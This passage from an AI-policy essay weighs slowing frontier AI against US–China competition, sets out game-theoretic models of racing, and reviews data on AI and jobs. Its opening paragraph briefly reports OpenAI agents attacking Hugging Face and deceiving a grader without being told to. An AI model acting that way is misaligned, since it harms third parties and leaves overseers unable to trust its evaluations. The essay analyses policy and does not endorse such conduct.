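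The GPT-2 episode shows that Amodei's colleagues were once too cautious about a weak model, which is poor evidence about a strong one. Lambert's point is harder to answer, because a model hacking when told to is not evidence that it seeks power. But OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face or to deceive the grader, and Amodei's warning about the internet requires only the same behaviour with more skill. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence for the fear of large cyberattacks than for the fear of extinction.

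### Positions more cautious than Amodei's

Some people think pacing does not go far enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The US does not have a large enough lead to cover a delay of more than 13 years, so the proposal depends on China's agreement much more than Amodei's does. Mowshowitz supports the November principles but objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way. He considers even the company's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

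*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the main difficulties are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. It is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international restraint, but notes that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that efforts on the scale required have many precedents when the will exists. If so, governments that refuse restraint today might accept it after a serious accident.

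### The national-security case for staying ahead

Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins is the simplest form of the competition argument. If the winner takes everything, no domestic benefit of a slowdown can make up for losing. Trump also said the country could have guardrails, so even he doesn't equate every restraint with losing.

The most serious version of the competition argument comes from Amodei. In his June essay, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and so on. A country three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. An authoritarian government with such a system might also be able to make its repression permanent, and nobody could then correct the mistake of having let it get ahead. In his November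 essay, Amodei adds that powerful AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone else has built carelessly. On this view, a country that worries about safety has another reason to stay ahead.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that pacing would keep the US from winning, whether by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. Anyone can download and modify these models, so rules that require an owner who can withdraw a faulty one are hard to apply once millions of people have copied it. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. This is a real drawback of Amodei's design. But China gained its lead while the US had no pacing law, so American restraint cannot have caused it.

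### Testing the competition argument

The argument that the US shouldn't slow AI development because China would benefit depends on five premises: China would not slow down too, its gain would last, the gain would be usable, restraint would slow the US substantially, and a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than American haste. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects versions of three of these premises, but some of the five are stronger than others.

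China probably will not slow down voluntarily in the near future. Sacks thinks it is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Amodei admits that such an agreement may be unrealistic. The main obstacle is verification. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Satellites could later count missiles for the SALT arms-control agreements, but they cannot show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions.

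China could still slow down without agreeing to it. Chip controls limit how much computing power its companies can buy. To the extent that Chinese companies progress by distilling American models, slower American progress would also slow them. Nobody knows how large this second effect would be, but because of it, a six-month American delay might shorten the American lead by less than six months.

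Leads in AI have usually been short, but the competition argument assumes that a lead would last. Townhall puts the gap between Meta's open models and the best closed ones at about four months and expects it to close by itself. If followers catch up that quickly, neither a Chinese lead nor the American lead that the competition argument is meant to protect would last long.

Recursive self-improvement could change this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival when its models double its speed of progress. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made another 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The leader is still six months ahead, but the gap in capability has doubled.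 If each generation of models speeds up research further, the gap in capability keeps growing.

The premise is therefore most plausible if AI is rapidly improving itself, which is also when Amodei and the experts on the forecasting panel would expect haste to be most dangerous. People who cite self-improvement to argue that the US must not lose a single month can't consistently dismiss the risk of losing control of AI.

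**The advantage would be usable.** A better model doesn't win a war by itself. Bauschard points out that somebody still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, make the drones and train the units that use them. Amodei's analogy of Marines against swordsmen describes a three-year lead, while the leads in this dispute are usually months. A lead of months might be enough for a cyberattack, which needs no factories, but the victim could use its own slightly older models to defend itself.

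Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey China. That is unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities: Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and if they avoided them, they could dominate democracies militarily. But the point does apply to the competition argument in general, because an AI system that its owners can't control gives them no usable advantage, whichever country they are in.

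**Restraint would slow development a lot.** The size of the delay varies greatly between the five principles. Risk assessments, tests and evaluators take staff and time, but they need not delay a model by much if companies do this work during training. The 60-to-90-day wait would slow research less than it appears to, because researchers could keep using the previous model and would lose only the extra help that the new one provides. Anthropic has kept its smaller-scale research going during its six-week delay and expects to recover some of the lost time that way.

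Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Investors do not seem to expect that outcome, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. But this is only one company's share price on one morning, and share prices move for many reasons.

The fifth principle is different because it would let the government block training until safety caught up, which could take weeks or years depending on how hard the safety problem turned out to be. Abiri's claim that safety rules don't slow innovation substantially may hold for audits, but supporters of pacing can't rely on it, because their policy is meant to slow development.

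The competition argument assumes that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than American haste. This is its weakest part, mainly because hardly anyone has compared the two dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, and Amodei agrees that it would be a grave danger. Neither man's statement includes a probability or an estimate of how much worse a three-month Chinese lead would be than an American one.

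Rushing can also help China directly. If a company trains a powerful model before securing it, spies may steal the weights and erase the company's whole lead. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A six-week delay to protect a model from theft could therefore preserve more of the lead than it loses.

A large American lead also has dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the advantage became lasting. That risk counts against Amodei's plan as well as Trump's, since Amodei wants to widen the lead to negotiate from it.

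The competition argument is strong against a long, unilateral halt to frontier development, which would use up any lead the US has. It is weak against tests, evaluators and short delays, and weakest against measures that stop rivals from stealing models. Most of Amodei's near-term proposals are of these milder kinds.

### What delay would cost

Slowing AI would delay its benefits even if China gained nothing from the slowdown. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The ChinaTalk panel discussed how an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures, but there seems to be no independent estimate of the benefits a slowdown would postpone.

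Lost growth is partly recoverable, since people who become richer a year later still become richer, but a delayed drug comes too late for people who die waiting for it. However, pacing would leave existing models in use, and medicine has other bottlenecks, such as the American and European approval processes, which typically take a drug candidate seven to eight years. In June Amodei proposed letting AI simulations replace some of the slower tests once the simulations prove reliable. If that shortened approval by a year, it could offset the delay from a one-year slowdown, although patients would get new drugs even earlier with the reform and no slowdown.

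Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lose that many. The forecasting panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. With a world population of about 8 billion, that is at least 80 million expected deaths. By this rough calculation, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it removed an eighth of the risk. Someone who agrees with Huang that the risk is tiny would reject the delay, and someone who expects less from AI in medicine would accept it for a smaller reduction in risk. Nobody has shown how much risk a year of safety work would remove.

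## Formal models of racing and slowing

Whether a slowdown at home backfires depends partly on how the rival responds and on how much worse the country considers an accident than losing the race. Game theorists and economists assign numbers to both factors, but most of these numbers are illustrative, so the assumptions behind them deserve more attention than the exact results.

### Two games that differ by one number

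Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow AI or race. They face the same payoffs, and higher is better.

| The country | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a thought experiment about two captured criminals, which researchers developed at RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). When the game is applied to two countries, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A country that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Promises to slow don't help, because each country does best by breaking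 its promise while the other keeps its own. Only a penalty of more than 1 point for racing alone would make slowing the better reply to a rival that slows.

The stag hunt changes only the lone racer's payoff, which falls from 4 to 2.5 because an accident with hastily built AI would hurt the racer too. A country now does best by slowing if it is sure its rival will slow, but still does best by racing if it expects its rival to race. Both countries slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these payoffs, a country should slow if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow. Reliable inspections could provide that confidence without the threat of punishment.

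The competition argument usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Under this formula, a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues always loses security. The formula has no term for accidents, so restraint can only count as a loss. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, as hawks often do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. It concludes that a race would raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI, which makes the contest a "trust dilemma", much like the stag hunt.

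Two countries are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma if each would keep slowing when it knew its rival had slowed, even if it could cheat undetected. Seeing them race doesn't show which game they are in, because countries that distrust each other also race in a stag hunt. Offers to sign a treaty don't show it either, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a treaty that bound them. As *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

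Evidence about what a lone racer gains would help answer that. Cheating would be less attractive if hastily built systems often escaped their developers' control, or if leads of several months brought little usable power. Proof that a short lead could disarm a rival would make cheating more attractive. Since governments act on what they believe, it would also help to know what they say in private and whether they have kept earlier agreements that they could have broken unnoticed.

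Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the US and China are fully racing yet. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. This is evidence against an all-out race, but China might be holding back because it prefers mutual restraint, because it lacks chips or because it doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Only the first reason would suggest a stag hunt.

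### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the winner's safety level determines the risk for everyone.

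A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

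*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The model's other cases give the following risks at µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
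| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because some teams learn that they have a reason to gamble. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 would therefore accept a 70% chance of disaster, even after giving up its whole lead for safety.

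More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. All of these results assume that the first AI built determines the whole outcome and that each team chooses once, without being able to respond to the others.

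### The best pace for one society

A slower pace could be right even for a country with no rivals. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch from an old technology to a better one, sector by sector. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For as long as nothing goes wrong, society becomes more confident that nothing will. If μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful and λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology would reveal itself, the belief changes at the rate

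dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their worked example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the new technology once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)].

O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, and g₀ and g₁ are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector would gain this year by switching. On the right, η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, δ is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The bracket is the total loss if the sector gets stuck with a harmful technology, and the factor in front of it is the chance of that happening this year.

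Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, η at 50% and growth with the old technology at 2%, with damage between one and five times output. If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology, all sectors should have adopted it after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. With this faster growth, the safest sectors should start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the dangerous sectors should wait longer because the damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

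Unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this if the rate varied by sector. Temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors is a simpler rule that would also be better than no regulation.

This is an argument for slowing deployment and diffusion, not for pausing training. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. For simplicity, they assume that society learns about the technology's harms without adopting it. If using AI in a few sectors were the only way to discover its dangers, some early adoption would be worth the risk.

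Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth is worth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone (δ here is a risk, not the damage in the previous model). Society should keep using AI until

v(c) = *g*/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less.

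If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *g*/δ is 10, and society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, and they should not use AI at all.

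In Jones's model, longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than extra wealth does. In a second version of the model, with a coefficient of 2, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while safety research lowers them. His later work, listed in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examines how much to spend on reducing the risk.

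Neither model includes a foreign rival. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a country that delays adoption loses some output but no power relative to other countries. A rival that adopted early might gain relative power, though its experience might also show other countries which uses were harmful.

Jones's numbers can be applied to two rival countries. Suppose each adds a 1% yearly risk of extinction for both by using AI. If they decided together, they would count the full 2% and stop at once. If each decides alone, it counts only its own 1%, because it can't change the other's, and uses AI for 40 years (on the logarithmic assumption). Measured as satisfaction weighted by the chance of survival, each country gets 6 if both stop and 4.5 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6.7 and the other gets 4.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though every payoff accounts for the risk of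 extinction and both countries judge that risk correctly. Adding accidents to the payoffs therefore turns the race into a stag hunt only if a country that races alone loses more from the risk it adds than it gains.

### Spending a lead

How long Amodei's rule would let a country slow down depends on its lead and on both countries' speeds. If its lead is L months and it slows down for T months, then

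lead after T months = L + (*f* − *r*)T,

where *f* is the leader's speed during the slowdown and *r* is the rival's, both as a share of normal speed. The lead is in months of progress at that normal speed.

In an illustrative case, a leader is 8 months ahead and works at half speed for a year (L = 8, *f* = 0.5, T = 12). It makes only 6 months of progress in those 12 months, so it reaches each new capability later than it would at full speed.

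| What the rival does | *r* | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Slows just as much | 0.5 | 8 months |
| Slows partly, because it depends on the leader's advances | 0.7 | 5.6 months |
| Keeps its pace | 1 | 2 months |
| Speeds up to exploit the slowdown | 1.2 | −0.4 months (it overtakes) |

The figure of 0.7 would be right if 60% of the rival's progress came from copying the leader's models and methods, because the rival would lose half of that 60% when the leader halved its speed. The leader could then work at half speed for 40 months before losing its lead, compared with 16 months against a rival that kept its pace. How much a rival copies is thus as important as the size of the lead, and may be harder to measure. Misjudging the lead can also be harmful. If the leader were really only 4 months ahead, a rival that kept its pace would be 2 months ahead by the end of the year.

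The formula shows how much time a leader has to be careful, but not whether it will use that time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the US should race partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not start a preventive war first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety when the time came. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to. Building a lead to use for safety also encourages the rival to hurry, which makes *r* larger.

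### What drives the newer models

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A safe victory is worth 1, and the catastrophe is a loss of C.

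If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

- Below C = 1.6, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the upper threshold even more, to 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

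A large gap between the states creates a different problem, because the leader should pause at a much lower value of C than its rival. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it should pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if the rival races. The rival should keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but the rival can win only by taking risks. An American lead would therefore make it more sensible for the United States to hold back and less sensible for China to do so.

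Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. The thresholds also depend on the generous assumption that a state that pauses can still win and that its AI is then perfectly safe. If a pause removed only part of the 15% risk, states would need a higher C before they chose to pause.

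*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second, leaving only the fear of coming second. This reasoning makes sense if a country expects the same disaster whoever builds the AI, but it doesn't hold in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a careful winner prevents the disaster. The models differ mainly in whether a country can make the world safer by being careful itself.

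Results from other models are similarly mixed. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider the returns countries earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about costs and timing. Roussel and colleagues say their model includes both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust problem. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once the players account for the risks that build up as AI advances.

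In all the races described so far, at least the decision to slow or race is usually made once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own speed *g*, as a share of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at the rate α with its own progress and shrink at the rate β with its rival's. Whether the firms race depends on the disaster rate they would face if they did:

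- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research runs at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace then gives up little speed. Funding safety research could therefore make restraint easier as well as reduce the danger directly. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for firms but think it might also apply to the US and China.

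They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge is dangerous. The two models differ in how firms can respond to what they learn. In the older model, firms can respond only by choosing a riskier safety level at the start. In the newer one, a firm that sees its rival cheating can start racing too, and that threat discourages cheating. If firms can hide their internal AI models until release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing works only if the rival notices soon enough. This supports Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies, provided that the evaluators' findings reach rivals quickly and the companies can still change course.

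In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a common limit would slow a race between three AI companies. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Gan assumes that racing companies take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model can't confirm them. Gan estimates that under a common limit chosen to serve their joint interests, the companies would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

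Companies race in this model because each wants to win the market and bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the market accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If one company adopts the common pace alone, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. The White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it requires audits but leaves companies free to choose their speed.

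If every company published its research findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too. A policy that slowed a race at home could therefore help a rival abroad catch up.

The common rule would also have to be very strict to lengthen the race to 69 months. By Gan's formula, the share of computing power that goes to research would have to fall below 0.1%. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% would lengthen the race only from 18 to 22 months, because the companies' total computing power keeps doubling every six months. A government that wanted the longer delay would have to stop nearly all work on stronger models at first, or limit the growth of computing power as well.

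The large fall in risk comes mostly from Gan's assumption that each year of safety research, at the companies' usual level of effort, cuts the danger of all later models by about 64%, even if the companies do little else in that time. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, a slower race would only leave people exposed to dangerous models for longer.

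## Employment data and the labour case for slower deployment

People who want to slow AI to protect jobs are mainly concerned with deployment, since no one loses a job to a model until employers use it. Their case is about speed, so someone can accept it and still expect AI to eventually create as many jobs as it destroys. Workers who lose their jobs need time to retrain, move or rebuild their income. If AI takes 30 years to take over an occupation, many of its workers can stay until they retire while young people choose other careers, but if it takes five, most of the workers have to look for new jobs at the same time.

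*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), projects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how much this reduces demand for labour. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These are projections, and whether a slowdown would help anyone now depends on how AI has already affected employment.

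### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over their tasks, and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

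The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

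The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations (resignations and layoffs) fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. Base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline in young workers' employment where people mostly use it to assist their own work. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general slowdown in hiring would follow that distinction.

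Other differences between occupations could still explain part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms with records since 2018, and adjusted for several of these differences.

| Adjustment | Employment growth at ages 22–25 in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
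| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but it is hard to know whether to do so. If graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figures are closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

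The timing also casts some doubt on the AI explanation, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, and that the other 17 need a different explanation. That is reasonable, but these figures imply a relative decline of about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT appeared, and a single cause operating continuously since 2020 would produce much the same pattern.

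The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and includes few with under ten employees. Large firms may have cut back first, or small new firms may have hired some of the people large firms turned away.

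Studies using other data are similarly divided. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also cites a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed hiring, particularly for junior jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found the same pattern at American firms that had adopted AI. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring at some firms, but the national effect could range from very small to substantial.

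### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

A joint report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, estimates the national shortfall in jobs. Its main finding, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the earlier trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been added if the trend had continued.

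The report attributes the shortfall to people not being hired in the first place, which agrees with the payroll study. But the 1.5 million figure is measured against a past trend, and AI is only one possible reason for the gap. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Job advertisements provide more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was modestly lower in the year to June 2026, at 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed.

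Goldman Sachs counted layoffs instead. According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, companies announced 208,000 job cuts for which they cited AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies do not refill, where the other two studies found most of the change. It may also include cuts that had other causes, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales. The monthly numbers also rise and fall more sharply than employers' use of AI is likely to. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

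Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above the industry's trend. These jobs don't cancel out the layoffs, because the two figures cover different periods and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* reports the bank's estimate that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and adds 9,000 by assisting them. Over a year, the net loss of 16,000 a month amounts to roughly 0.1% of American payroll jobs.

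People who lose jobs to AI seem to take longer to recover, which supports the labour case more directly than any count of jobs. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 workers who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. It classified 30% of them as probably displaced by AI, based on their occupation, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the post, but nobody asked the workers whether AI was the reason. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that, among those who lost their jobs from 2025 on, this group searched for about a month longer than other laid-off workers and was about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The extra delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Before 2023, the same kinds of workers had fared no worse than others.

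People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* describes an OECD survey in which employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff. This may be because successful firms are more likely both to hire and to buy new technology.

### How unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls

US unemployment was only 4% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Firms can shrink without layoffs by replacing only some of the people who leave. For example, a firm with 100 employees that loses ten in a year and hires six shrinks by 4%. Current employees notice little, but applicants find four of every ten openings gone. If the number of people looking for work falls at the same time, unemployment need not rise.

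The supply of workers is weakening. KESQ's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University forecast that more than 18 million college-educated workers will leave the labour force between 2024 and 2032, while fewer than 14 million enter it. Birth rates have been falling for decades, and immigration has dropped sharply. The unemployment rate misses some people hurt by weak hiring. Graduates who take café jobs count as employed, and those who stay at university and aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed.

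A shortage of workers doesn't guarantee every graduate a job, because the openings are often for nurses, teachers, engineers and construction workers. But retirements make the shortfall in white-collar employment harder to interpret. Some posts may be empty because employers no longer want them filled, and others because nobody suitable applied. Researchers can't say how much of the shortfall slower deployment would have prevented until they can compare similar firms that did and did not adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

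### The economics of slowing automation

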